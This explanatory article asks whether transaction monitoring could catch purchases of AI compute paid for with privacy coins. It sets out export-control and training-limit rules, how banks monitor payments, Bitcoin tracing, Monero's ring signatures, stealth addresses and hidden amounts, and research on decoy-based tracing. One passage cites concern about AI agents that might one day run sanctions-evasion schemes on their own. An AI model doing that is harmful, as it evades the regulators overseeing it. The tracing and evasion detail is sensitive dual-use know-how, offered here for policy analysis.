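# Can transaction monitoring detect AI compute bought with privacy coins?

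## What would payment monitoring of AI compute have to detect?

Transaction monitoring means searching payment records for signs of forbidden payments. Banks use it to find money laundering and sanctions breaches. Some AI governance researchers want governments to use it to find people who break a rule by buying computing power. Their proposals assume that a bank or an investigator can read the payment. Privacy coins undermine that assumption because they are cryptocurrencies whose public record hides the payer, the payee, the amount or all three. Monero is the main example. How much a privacy coin hinders monitoring depends on what information the monitor needs, which in turn depends on what people buy when they buy computing power for AI and which of those purchases break a rule.

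### Compute and the two ways to buy it

People in the field call computing power "compute". Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a huge body of text, images or other data. Each adjustment takes many arithmetic operations, called FLOP (short for floating-point operations), and training runs are usually measured in total FLOP. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on the industry, listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

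An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI uses as its yardstick, sustains very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to do the arithmetic for Grok 4, and a hundred thousand working together would need a little under five months.

Developers go to these lengths because bigger training runs have kept producing better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, about 3.5-fold a year, partly because a dollar buys more computing power each year.

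A developer can buy chips or rent them. A developer that buys chips also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling, and the largest sites, which draw a gigawatt, take about two years to build. Renting is quicker. A compute provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or CoreWeave runs the machines and bills the customer for the time. Two of the biggest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

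Buying chips leaves a shipment, an invoice for a named product, and possibly a customs record. Renting compute by the hour sends nothing physical across a border, and the payment looks like the cloud bills that many ordinary companies pay every month.

Regulators are drawn to compute because it is a better target than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that compute is physical, measurable and concentrated among a few companies, with TSMC alone manufacturing about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Tracking compute is therefore a sensible place to start for a government that wants to know who is training a very large model, but tracking payments for compute may not work as well.

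### When a purchase breaks a rule

An unauthorised purchase of compute is one that breaks a rule, and the clearest examples today are breaches of export controls. The United States has for years restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad.

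On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to close the gap with a new rule. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips that go to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Press accounts disagree on when the rule started. Inquisitr reported a 90-day delay, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), published a few days later, gives a start date of November 19, citing the responsible bureau.

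This rule is awkward for a payment monitor because whether the chips need a licence depends on which customers will rent them from the data centre, even if the chips, building and price are the same. A bank that handles the payment for the chips learns nothing from it about those customers.

A general limit on the size of training runs is another possible rule, but so far it is only a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, explains the usual form. The parties set a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible, measured in total FLOP or FLOP per second, and then verify the use of all compute above it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text that would prohibit large-scale training outright and require owners to switch off any chips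 about which inspectors could not get enough assurance. The UN brief describes a milder scheme, also still under discussion, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before a large run and compute providers would check the notification before granting access. The European Union's AI Act allows training above its threshold of around 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing it triggers a duty to notify the authorities and other obligations.

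### What banks would look for

The fullest account of payment monitoring is a short one in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The paper reviews ten ways to catch a country that is hiding a training run or data centre from the other parties to an agreement, including satellite images, electricity use, customs records, whistleblowers and "financial intelligence". To gather financial intelligence, governments would require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, watch payments to known makers of AI chips, and compare the financial data with customs records. Inspectors could then investigate payments to chip makers with no matching import, or imports with no plausible payer.

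Payment monitoring of AI compute would be modeled on the suspicious activity reports that banks file. In most countries, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who a customer is before serving them, which gives the bank some idea of what payments to expect. When a payment doesn't fit, the bank files a report with a government office, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Investigators there can compare it with reports from other banks. Wasil and colleagues cite one case as a precedent, in which a bank's report in the early 2010s led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

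The bribery case is a fair precedent for the reporting system but a weak one for AI. A single success does not establish a success rate. Bribes also tend to look suspicious when examined, because the money goes to an official or to a company that does no business, whereas a purchase of AI chips by a company that uses them looks legitimate even on close inspection.

Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that many AI-related purchases may have legitimate alternative uses, which makes it hard to tell authorised activity from unauthorised. Changes in the market have since made this harder. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Large payments for AI hardware are no longer unusual, so a bank that flagged all of them would mostly be reporting ordinary business.

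They also acknowledge that the method may be disproportionately invasive, that bank secrecy laws and poor cooperation between countries restrict it, and that a buyer could use shell companies to hide its identity from the bank. The secrecy laws are a more serious problem than they seem. Wasil and colleagues class financial intelligence among the methods that a government can use without the suspect country's consent. That is true for payments that pass through banks in the government's own country, but for a payment between two foreign banks, someone abroad has to agree to share the record.

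The listed flags cover hardware and the companies that make it. They omit rented compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Extending the flags to cloud bills would be simple in principle, but it would add far more payments, and more routine ones, with no customs records to compare them against.

Even for chips, a bank's legal duty to report can be indirect. *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Financial Intelligence* (Fazzi, 2026) compares UK and Swiss law as of September 2025. Neither country's export control law required banks to report suspected breaches. Reports had to be made under the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, a route that Fazzi calls prone to inefficiencies in practice. By then the UK had created a separate duty to report suspected breaches of trade sanctions, so legislators can close this kind of gap.

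Payment monitoring could still be useful as one layer among several, as Wasil and colleagues intended. Investigators could then use customs data or an insider's account to explain a payment that a bank found odd. Other work on verification relies mainly on other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that finding hidden data centres looks difficult and recommends tracking the chips instead. On that view, a payment record is useful mainly for showing that some chips changed hands.

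A more recent proposal would have the seller check customers, rather than the bank. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Arnold (2026) calls for "compute-KYC", under which governments would require cloud companies to verify the identity of clients who rent high-performance capacity. Arnold is concerned about sanctions evasion by states such as North Korea and Iran, and in particular about AI agents that might one day run whole evasion schemes by themselves. Arnold argues that sanctions regimes mostly focus on financial transactions, but the agents also need computing power and hosting, so enforcement should cover cloud companies too.

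The proposal is not about limits on training. Running agents on an existing model takes far less compute than training a frontier model, so a threshold that suits Arnold's purpose would presumably cover many customers of no interest to a training agreement. The same paper also finds that generative AI can mass-produce convincing driving licences and bank statements, which weakens any identity check. Still, compute-KYC has one clear advantage over bank monitoring, because it works at the point of sale. A provider that has verified its customers knows who they are whether they pay by bank transfer or in Monero.

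An informal proposal called "AML for AI" uses the term anti-money-laundering (AML) loosely. It would combine public information to show who is building large AI facilities, drawing on company registrations and ownership chains, server shipments, building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images. It would cover shell companies that might buy the equipment, but not their payments. Leaving payments out is probably realistic for anyone working from open sources, since outsiders cannot read bank records.

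### Tracing on an open ledger

Outsiders can read payments made with most cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses a public ledger instead of a bank. The ledger lists every transaction ever made, and thousands of computers copy and check it so that nobody can spend the same coins twice.

The ledger records outputs rather than balances like a bank's. An output is an amount of coins that one transaction creates and a later transaction spends whole. Each output sits at an address, a string of characters that works as a pseudonym, and users can make as many addresses as they like. Because a transaction has to spend an output whole, it usually creates one new output for the payment and another for the change, which goes back to the payer. Linking every output to the transaction that spends it produces a network called the transaction graph, which anyone with a computer can draw for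 Bitcoin.

*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) described how the ownership of bitcoins is anonymous but their flow is visible to everyone, and showed how to trace that flow back to the owners. As an invented example, suppose the ledger contains these six transactions, with fees left out.

| Transaction | Outputs it spends | Outputs it creates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one from an exchange | 50 coins at address A |
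| 2 | one from the exchange | 30 coins at address B |
| 3 | the 50 at A and the 30 at B | 72 coins at address S, 8 coins at address C |
| 4 | one from the exchange | 20 coins at address A |
| 5 | the 8 at C and the 20 at A | 27 coins at address T, 1 coin at address D |
| 6 | the outputs at S and T, and 1 coin at address R | 100 coins at a new address |

An investigator begins by grouping addresses. Transaction 3 spends the outputs at A and B together, which requires signatures for both, so A and B very likely have the same owner. The original Bitcoin design paper warns that transactions with several inputs necessarily reveal a common owner, in a passage reproduced in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *The Quotable Satoshi*.

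Transaction 3 alone does not show which of its two new outputs was the payment. Transaction 5 does, because it spends C together with A. The owner of A therefore also owns C, so the 8 coins at C were change and the 72 coins at S were the payment. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) searched Bitcoin's history for later transactions that reveal the change in this way. After filtering, they had 35.26 million transactions whose change they could identify.

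The investigator next labels addresses by transacting with the services that own them. The investigator rents an hour from a compute provider, pays 1 coin to the address it gives, R, and labels R as the provider's. When the provider later combines its income in transaction 6, it spends R together with S and T, so the label spreads to all three. Opening an account at the exchange and withdrawing a few coins labels the exchange's addresses in the same way. Meiklejohn and colleagues used this method in 344 transactions with mining pools, wallet services, exchanges, shops and gambling sites, and spread each label to every address that their grouping tied to it.

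The exchange sent 100 coins to one unknown owner, who passed 99 to a known seller of compute and kept 1. The ledger doesn't include the owner's name, but the exchange sent coins to A and B at a customer's request, and if it follows KYC rules, it knows who that customer is. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) calls a link to an exchange arguably the most important piece of information in practice because police can ask the exchange for its customer data.

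Grouping addresses that are spent together assumes they have a single owner, which is wrong when Bitcoin users deliberately build joint transactions. It also misses users who never spend from two addresses together. Software can guess which output is change from other clues, such as round amounts, but Möser and Narayanan found that most of the 26 rules of thumb they tested caught only 10 to 30 per cent of change outputs. When they used predicted change to merge addresses, even with a strict cut-off, they combined unrelated users into one giant group and had to add constraints to prevent it.

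Address labels have their own error rate. Police have seized the servers of several illegal services, and the true lists of addresses on them allow an unusually good test of the labels. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared such records from three services with the labels given by Chainalysis, the leading tracing company. Accuracy ranged from 24.54 to 94.85 per cent, with false positives below 0.5 per cent. Chainalysis's labels were therefore nearly always right, but for some services most addresses had none. A monitor using such labels to watch compute providers would seldom accuse the wrong company, but it could miss most of the payments to a provider that the tracing firm had covered badly.

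Whatever the payment system, a monitor needs to know who paid, who received the money, and how much. A bank has all of this in its own records, though it may know the parties only by the names on the accounts. Bitcoin's public ledger shows the amount, and grouping and labeling addresses can often identify the payer and recipient. Monero hides the amount and the recipient's address and obscures the link to the payer, so the steps in the example do not work for it.

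The fourth fact is what the buyer did with the compute, which no ledger of any kind records. This may matter little under an export control, since much of the case rests on who the customer is. But a case under a limit on training runs depends entirely on how the compute was used. The 99 coins in the example might have paid for training a model above the limit or for answering customers' questions with an existing model, and the six transactions would look the same.

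## What do ring signatures remove from the transaction graph?

Suppose the buyer in the Bitcoin example had made transaction 3 in Monero. The buyer spends outputs of 50 and 30 coins, pays 72 coins to the compute provider and takes back 8 as change. Like Bitcoin, Monero records outputs on a public ledger, so a monitor can look up the transaction but can read very little of it.

| What the buyer did | What an observer sees |
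|---|---|
| Spent the 50-coin output | 16 earlier outputs, one signature and one key image |
| Spent the 30-coin output | 16 earlier outputs, one signature and one key image |
| Paid 72 coins to the provider | A new output at an address nobody has used before, with an unreadable amount |
| Took back 8 coins in change | Another new output of the same kind |

The observer also sees the fee and the approximate time. Neither shows that the payment was for compute, nor do the two new outputs, which any ordinary payment with change produces. Ring signatures hide only the payer, and Monero uses separate techniques to hide the payee and the amount.

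### The payer

A Bitcoin transaction identifies each output it spends and includes a signature from the owner. A Monero wallet lists a ring of 16 outputs for each one it spends. One is the real spend, and the other 15 are decoys that the wallet software picks from the ledger without needing their owners' consent. The wallet then makes a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds the private key to one output in the ring but does not show which one. *Monero will undergo a network upgrade on 16th July, 2022* (sethforprivacy, 2022) announced the increase from 11 ring members to 16, and Monero (2022) later moved the upgrade to August 13.

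How well a ring signature hides the payer depends on how plausible the other ring members are as signers. *Foundations of Ring Sampling* (Ronge, Egger et al., 2021) gives the example of Alice, who forms a ring with Bob and Charlie. If an observer knows that Bob and Charlie are unlikely to have signed, Alice has little anonymity left, even if the cryptography is sound. In Monero, some ring members are more likely than others to be the real spend, so an observer can do better than guessing at random among the 16.

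Even when every member of a ring is equally likely to be the output being spent, the ring rules out every other output on the ledger. The ledger holds more than 150 million outputs, according to monero.how. A monitor who already suspects a particular output can therefore rule it out if it is not in the ring.

A Monero ring contains 16 outputs, several of which might belong to the same person, and none has a name attached. John D. Cook's *How stealth addresses work in Monero* (2025) describes the payer as one of 16 people, which is useful shorthand but not quite right.

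Bitcoin's computers stop people from spending an output twice by checking which outputs have already been spent. Monero's computers cannot make this check because ring signatures hide which output is being spent. Each ring signature therefore comes with a key image, a value that the wallet calculates from the private key of the output being spent. The calculation uses points on an elliptic curve. Software can add these points or multiply one by a whole number, but nobody has a practical way to recover the number from the product.

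Monero's documentation gives the key image as I = x·Hₚ(P), where P is the output's address, x is its private key and Hₚ(P) is a curve point that anyone can derive from P. Each output has exactly one key image, so if the buyer tried to spend the 50-coin output again, even with 15 different decoys, the same image would appear and the network would reject the transaction. An observer doesn't know x, so they can't tell which of the 16 outputs the image came from.

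From the key image, a monitor can tell that one member of the ring has been spent, but cannot rule out any member. Overlapping rings can provide an exception. In *Toxic Decoys*, Cachin and Wicht (2025) describe two transactions whose rings consist of the same two outputs. Each transaction must have spent a different output, so the monitor knows that both are spent, though not which transaction spent which. The monitor can then rule out both outputs in any later ring that includes them. Without such an overlap, a monitor who knew that an output belonged to a compute provider could not tell whether the provider had spent it.

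### The payee

A provider that accepts Monero can give every customer the same address, and that address will never appear on the ledger. For each payment, the customer's wallet uses the provider's address to create a new one-time address, also called a stealth address. John D. Cook explains the arithmetic using a restaurant as the seller, and it works the same way for a compute provider.

The provider's published address contains two public keys, A = aG and S = sG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. The provider keeps the numbers a and s secret. The customer's wallet picks a random number r and includes R = rG in the transaction. It then puts rA through a hash function, which nobody can practically reverse, to get a number k. The wallet sends the coins to the one-time address P = kG + S.

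The provider's wallet can find the payment because aR and rA both equal arG, so the wallet gets the same k. It then checks whether kG + S equals P, and it runs this check on every new transaction on the ledger. Only the provider can spend the coins, since the private key for P is k + s.

An observer sees R and P but doesn't know a or r, so they cannot connect P with the provider. Two payments to the same provider look no more alike than payments to two unrelated recipients. serhack.me's *Monero Stealth Address* notes that only the customer and the merchant know for certain that the money passed between them.

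One-time addresses also protect the payer. The 50-coin output that the buyer spends has its own one-time address, created when the exchange sent the coins. An observer who identified the real spend in the ring would learn that address but not the buyer's name.

### The amount

Each new output carries a commitment instead of a readable amount. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, and Monero's has the form C = xG + aH, where a is the amount (not the view key, as in the last example), x is a blinding number, and H is a second fixed point. If the commitment left out xG, an observer could confirm a guess of 72 coins by calculating 72H and comparing it with the commitment. The output also contains the amount in encrypted form, which the provider decrypts with a key derived from the secret it shares with the buyer.

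The network still has to check that the buyer has not created coins from nothing, and *A Holistic Security Analysis of Monero Transactions* (Cremers, Loss and Wagner, 2024) explains how. Commitments can be added together, so ignoring fees, the commitments to 50 and 30 should have the same sum as the commitments to 72 and 8. The wallet chooses blinding numbers that make the two sums equal. Anyone can then compare the sums without learning that each stands for 80 coins.

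This check needs two refinements. If the wallet reused the commitments on the outputs it was spending, the real spends would be identifiable because the decoys' commitments would not balance. The wallet therefore makes a new commitment for each amount, and the ring signature proves that the new commitment matches the amount in the real spend. The arithmetic also wraps round like the hours on a clock, so a cheat could pass off outputs of 1,000,080 and minus 1,000,000 coins as 80. To prevent this, each transaction includes a further proof that every amount lies in the permitted range.

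Noether (2016) worked out this way of hiding amounts for Monero, which had previously shown them. In the older design, a ring could only contain outputs of the same amount. Kumar, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *A Traceability Analysis of Monero's Blockchain*, examined the ledger up to February 2017 and found that 93 per cent of about 1.34 million different amounts occurred only once. This was a serious weakness, because an output of such an amount had no possible decoys. Now that amounts are hidden, an output of any size can be a decoy for any other.

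A fourth protection, Dandelion++, works outside the ledger. An observer can try to identify the sender's network address by watching which computer first passes a transaction on, and Dandelion++ makes this harder, as *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026) explains.

### Following coins through rings

Grouping addresses by joint spending, the first step in the Bitcoin example, fails on Monero. In the Monero version of transaction 3, the observer sees two rings of 16 outputs each, which allow 256 pairs. The buyer owns one of those pairs, but the observer doesn't know which. Treating all 32 outputs as the buyer's would include 30 decoys.

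The mistake would then spread. Every spend uses 15 decoys, so if people spend about as many outputs as they create, the average output serves as a decoy about 15 times. Each wrongly grouped output would add the members of other rings to the group, and after a few rounds most of the ledger would seem to have a single owner. Möser and Narayanan had a similar problem on Bitcoin, where the only errors came from wrong guesses about which outputs were change.

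Labels fail for the same reason. An investigator can still label one output by paying the provider, but that output will appear in perhaps 16 rings, and the investigator can't tell which of those transactions the provider made.

Ring signatures still leave one clue to common ownership, which appears when two outputs of a single transaction later turn up in different rings of another transaction. Random decoy selection would seldom include both, so they are probably the real spends. Kumar and colleagues found that guesses based on this clue were right 95 per cent of the time on older transactions, where they could check the answers. They could not check guesses about transactions with hidden amounts. The clue is also of little use for finding a compute provider whose customers all pay in separate transactions.

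A monitor could instead start from one payment and follow the coins backwards. Suppose, to keep the counting simple, that every transaction spends just one output. The payment has a ring of 16, so there are 16 candidates for the output it spent. An earlier transaction created each candidate, and each of those transactions has 16 candidates of its own:

| Steps back | Candidate paths, at most | Chance that one picked blindly is right |
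|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 1 in 256 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 1 in 4,096 |

Overlapping rings reduce the number of different outputs, because several paths can lead to the same one. If each transaction spends two outputs, there are 32 paths after one step, 1,024 after two and 32,768 after three. The number of true paths also grows, to two, four and eight, so the chance of picking a true one after a given number of steps is the same as in the simple case. After seven steps, the simple case gives about 268 million paths, more than the number of outputs on the whole ledger.

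Following coins forwards is no easier. Venturi, Jerico-Yoldi and colleagues (2025), in *ART*, built a graph for Monero that represents rings as well as transactions and addresses. It connects each output to every ring that includes it, whether as a real spend or as a decoy, and grows exponentially with each step. They organised the graph around transactions because Monero has no lasting addresses whose behaviour they could study.

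The 4,096 paths are few compared with Monero's daily traffic. *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025) counted 371,206 transactions in a fortnight, or about 26,500 a day. A computer can go through 4,096 paths quickly, but it needs some way to tell the true path from the others.

Finding an exchange at the end of a path is weak evidence. If one output in fifty came from a certain exchange, about five of the 256 paths at the second step would lead there by chance. Police would have several customers to ask about, possibly none of whom made the purchase.

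### If a monitor could decode every ring

If a monitor could correctly identify the real spend in every ring on the ledger, it would recover all the links between transactions and could use most of the Bitcoin method. It could group outputs that were spent together and, if the buyer later spent the change along with other coins, distinguish the change from the payment.

One-time addresses would not prevent this. *RFC-0203/Stealth addresses*, part of the documentation for another cryptocurrency, Tari, acknowledges that although nobody can link such addresses by calculation, a transaction that spends from several of them still suggests a common owner.

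Labels could also spread again, from the investigator's 1-coin payment at one end of the trail and from coins withdrawn from an exchange at the other. Together they would link the exchange to an unknown buyer, and that buyer to a known seller of compute.

The monitor would still miss any income that the provider never spent in the same transaction as an already labelled output. Chainalysis's labels have the same kind of gap even on Bitcoin, where every link is visible.

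The monitor would not see amounts either. The chain would look the same whether the buyer had spent 72 coins or a hundredth of one coin, so the monitor could not use it to pick out purchases big enough to matter. An exchange's records could narrow the range. If they showed withdrawals of 50 and 30 coins, and the decoded ledger showed the buyer spending exactly those outputs, the provider could have received at most 80 coins. The records could also supply the buyer's name if the exchange had checked it.

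The provider could show exactly how much it received by sharing its private view key, the number a in the one-time address example. The key reveals incoming payments and their amounts but doesn't allow anyone to spend the coins. Monero's *Stealth Address* suggests sharing it for accounting and auditing, but warns that it is unreliable for this because it cannot track outgoing payments. That drawback matters less to a monitor who only wants to know what a seller received.

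Monero's early history came close to this thought experiment. Kumar and colleagues identified the real spend with certainty for 88 per cent of the inputs they examined, mainly because about two thirds of inputs had used no decoys. Amounts were also visible in nearly all the transactions they studied. An investigator at the time had most of the links and amounts but still needed outside information to identify the owners of one-time addresses.

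Now suppose instead that ring signatures still hide which output is being spent, but every output shows its amount and the payee's published address. A monitor who knew the compute provider's address would see 72 coins arrive from one of 16 possible sources. The monitor could not be sure who paid, but could add up everything the provider received and compare the total with its declared sales. For a government watching a limited number of compute sellers, this would probably be more useful than a complete set of links without amounts. One-time addresses and hidden amounts, rather than ring signatures, prevent an observer from seeing that a compute seller has received money.

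### Coins with optional privacy

Zcash, the best-known alternative to Monero, lets users choose between transparent addresses, which work much like Bitcoin's, and a shielded pool, which hides payments made inside it. If a compute seller takes payment at a transparent address, a monitor can trace it in the usual way. Amounts are also visible when coins move into or out of the pool, and Kenbak's *Zcash Block Explorer & Privacy Analytics* lets anyone look up transparent addresses and see amounts for recent shielded activity. Regular patterns of use can also identify people who use the pool. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) cites research showing that Zcash's founders and miners withdrew coins in recognisable periodic patterns. But if the buyer and seller both stay inside the pool, a monitor has even less to work with than on Monero, because the payer proves ownership of some output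 among all those in the pool, rather than one in a ring of 16. Monero plans a similar change with an upgrade called FCMP++, but it had no launch date in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* (2026).

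## How much does decoy selection give away, and for how long?

A ring hides the payer only if its decoys look like real spends. Monero hides amounts and owners, so an observer can most easily compare the outputs by age, the time between an output's creation and the transaction whose ring includes it. People often spend coins soon after receiving them. For example, a buyer of compute might withdraw coins from an exchange and pay the provider the same afternoon. If the wallet filled the rest of the ring with outputs from last year, the real spend would stand out.

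Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 per cent of real spends use outputs less than a day old, but only 5 per cent of decoys are that young. A young output is then eight times as common among real spends as among decoys, while an older one is only about 0.63 times as common (60 per cent against 95). In a ring with one young member and 15 older ones, the young one has a weight of 8 out of a total of about 17.5, so an observer who picks it will be right 46 per cent of the time, rather than one time in 16. If decoys had the same spread of ages as real spends, all 16 members would be equally likely to be the real spend, and the observer could only guess.

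The effective ring size is one divided by the chance of identifying the real spend with the best available guess. The 16-member ring in the example therefore has an effective size of about 2.2.

Monero (2025), a post on the project's website, cites Ronge and colleagues among several papers suggesting that decoys whose ages closely match those of real spends give nearly the best privacy possible for a given ring size. A small error in estimating those ages provably reduces anonymity only slightly, but a close estimate is hard to get because Monero is designed to hide which outputs people really spend.

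### The early ledger

Monero's first wallets picked decoys evenly from all earlier outputs of the same amount, so most decoys were old. They also let users add no decoys at all, which did even more damage to privacy. A spend without decoys reveals which output it uses, so an observer can rule out that output in every other ring that includes it. If only one member of a ring is left, that member is the real spend, and the observer can rule it out in other rings in turn.

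Kumar and colleagues traced 88 per cent of inputs with certainty, counting each spent output as one input. In *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2017), Möser, Soska and colleagues independently traced 63 per cent of the inputs that had at least one decoy (3.94 million of 6.26 million), using the ledger up to April 15, 2017. Adding the 12.2 million inputs without decoys raises the share to about 87 per cent, close to the first study's figure. Nearly a quarter of the inputs with ten or more decoys were traceable, even though their owners had presumably wanted more privacy than most.

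For the inputs that elimination could not settle, Möser and colleagues guessed that the newest member of the ring was the real spend. This guess was right for 92 per cent of the inputs where they knew the answer. That figure overstates the method's overall accuracy, because old decoys make a ring easier both to trace by elimination and to guess. To correct for this, the researchers simulated transactions and estimated that the newest member was the real spend in 80 per cent of all inputs with decoys.

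They also sent their own payments with the standard wallet. When they waited an average of 30 minutes between payments, picking the newest ring member identified the coin actually spent 95 per cent of the time. This fell to 90 per cent with an average wait of four hours and 42 per cent with a day, although the last figure comes from only 12 payments. A ring evidently gave far more protection to people who held their coins longer.

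Several fixes followed. In March 2016 the network began refusing rings with fewer than three members. The minimum rose to five in 2017 and seven in 2018, and since October 2018 every ring has had the same size, first 11 and now 16. Transactions with hidden amounts, which started in January 2017, stopped the chain of elimination because their rings can contain only outputs with hidden amounts, and those could never be spent without decoys.

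The developers also made wallets choose more recent decoys. From December 2016, wallets drew about a quarter of their decoys from the previous five days. In September 2017 the developers raised the share to half and shortened the period. In October 2018 they adopted a formula based on the real spends that Möser and colleagues had uncovered.

*An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (Hinteregger and Haslhofer, 2018) tested whether the fixes made by summer 2018 had worked. The test needed recent transactions whose real spend was known, and forks provided some. In a fork, a group copies the ledger and continues it as a separate currency, so anyone who held coins before the split can spend them once on each ledger. The same key image then appears with two different rings, and the real spend has to be in both.

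Using the forks, researchers could trace 73,321 of the 1,565,858 inputs with decoys from April to August 2018, compared with 25,256 without the forks. On recent transactions, picking the newest member did no better than guessing at random.

Hinteregger and Haslhofer point out a weakness in that test. Most of their known answers came from people spending coins they had held since before a fork. Those coins were older than usual, so the newest-member guess was bound to do badly. The test shows that this crude shortcut had probably stopped working, but it doesn't rule out a more careful use of ages.

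The share of inputs that researchers could trace with certainty fell steeply all the same:

| Inputs with at least one decoy | Smallest ring allowed | Traced with certainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | 1 | 77% | Möser and colleagues |
| March to December 2016 | 3 | 62% | Möser and colleagues |
| December 2016 to April 2017, amounts visible | 3 | 40% | Möser and colleagues |
| April to August 2018 | 7 | 4.7%, using forks | Hinteregger and Haslhofer |

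### The limits of elimination

Elimination can do more than follow chains from spends without decoys. If a group of rings contains only as many different outputs as rings, those rings must have spent all of the outputs. The pair of identical two-output rings described earlier is the smallest case. Finding every such group is provably the best possible form of elimination, because it gives the same result as checking every way of matching rings to outputs without spending any output twice. Checking every matching directly would be far too large a task for any computer.

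The obvious way to search for the groups is too slow to be practical, so earlier researchers used an approximation. Vijayakumaran (2023), in *Analysis of CryptoNote Transaction Graphs Using the Dulmage-Mendelsohn Decomposition*, found a fast, exact method in graph theory and ran it on Monero's ledger. Few hidden-amount transactions could be traced, even with data from four forks. The simple chain method traced none in the records up to January 4, 2022. The ledger contained one hidden-amount ring whose five members had all been spent from that same ring, but other researchers had built it to show that this was possible.

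This is stronger evidence than another failed attack would be, because the method is optimal and so a monitor with the same rings cannot deduce anything more from them with certainty. To learn more, the monitor would have to rely on probabilities or on information from outside the rings, such as a fork or an exchange's records.

Some theory also helps explain why overlapping rings give away so little. Researchers studied a system that divides all outputs into fixed groups and fills each ring from a single group. They found, partly by proof and partly by experiment, that an observer who analyses all the overlaps does at most about twice as well as random guessing, provided that the ring size grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of users. The result is not guaranteed to hold for Monero, which does not sort its outputs into groups. Cachin and Wicht propose such groups, which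 they call bins, to let a network discard old records without revealing who spent what.

Software mistakes can give away much more than the design does. Hammad and Victor (2024), in *Monero Traceability Heuristics*, studied several of them for the tracing company TRM Labs. The most serious was in code that many popular wallets shared. A Monero output becomes spendable after ten blocks, or about 20 minutes. Because of an off-by-one error, the wallets never picked decoys of exactly that age. If a ring contained one output exactly ten blocks old, that output was almost certainly the real spend.

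The error went unnoticed for about four years, until April 2023, and it exposes roughly 1.37 million spends. On a test network where the real spends were known, the ten-block-old output was the real spend in all but two of 92,954 rings. Accuracy on the main ledger must be somewhat lower, because the rule picked 3,112 outputs as the real spend in more than one ring, and an output can be spent only once. Even so, the ring may have given no effective protection to someone who paid for compute 20 minutes after receiving coins in 2021.

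The other clues did less well. A rule for spotting miners who combine their earnings had a reported precision of 94.59 per cent, but it misidentified the real spend in all 142 cases that Hammad and Victor could check. The precision is high because correctly labelled decoys count towards it, and a rule that picks the wrong member of a ring of 16 still labels 14 of the 15 decoys correctly. A monitor trying to follow a payment needs to find the real spend, so the 142 failures matter more than the precision figure.

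After Hammad and Victor applied all these clues together, the average ring in October 2023 still had more than 14 of its 16 members left. This remaining ring size counts every member that an observer cannot rule out, regardless of whether some are much likelier than others.

### The 2025 estimate

By then, the formula for picking decoys was out of date. It was based on spending patterns from Monero's first three years, when the network handled less than a tenth of its 2025 traffic. The developers could not simply repeat the study behind it, because the study needed traceable transactions and their fixes had stopped new ones from appearing.

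Rucknium, a pseudonymous researcher with the Monero Research Lab, found a way to estimate the ages of real spends without tracing any of them. Donations from Monero users paid for most of the project, called OSPEAD (Optimal Static Parametric Estimation of Arbitrary Distributions). In the invented example from earlier, suppose 100 rings contain 115 outputs less than a day old. Decoys should account for 75 of these, which is 5 per cent of the 1,500 decoys. The other 40 must be real spends, so 40 of the 100 spends used an output less than a day old, though the calculation does not show which 40.

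Subtracting the decoys only works if the observer knows how wallets pick them, and some wallets use their own rules. OSPEAD therefore first uses a statistical method to separate rings made by the standard rule from the rest, and then subtracts the decoys.

An observer with a good estimate of the ages can pick the member of each ring most likely to be the real spend, an attack called the MAP decoder. Rucknium's *Performance Evaluation* puts the attack's average success rate at 23.5 per cent against users of the standard decoy rule since August 2022, compared with 6.25 per cent (1 in 16) for a blind guess. The project's repository, *Optimal Static Parametric Estimation of Arbitrary Distributions (OSPEAD)*, describes the figures as preliminary and adds that success before August 2022 may have been higher, though Rucknium did not have time to measure it.

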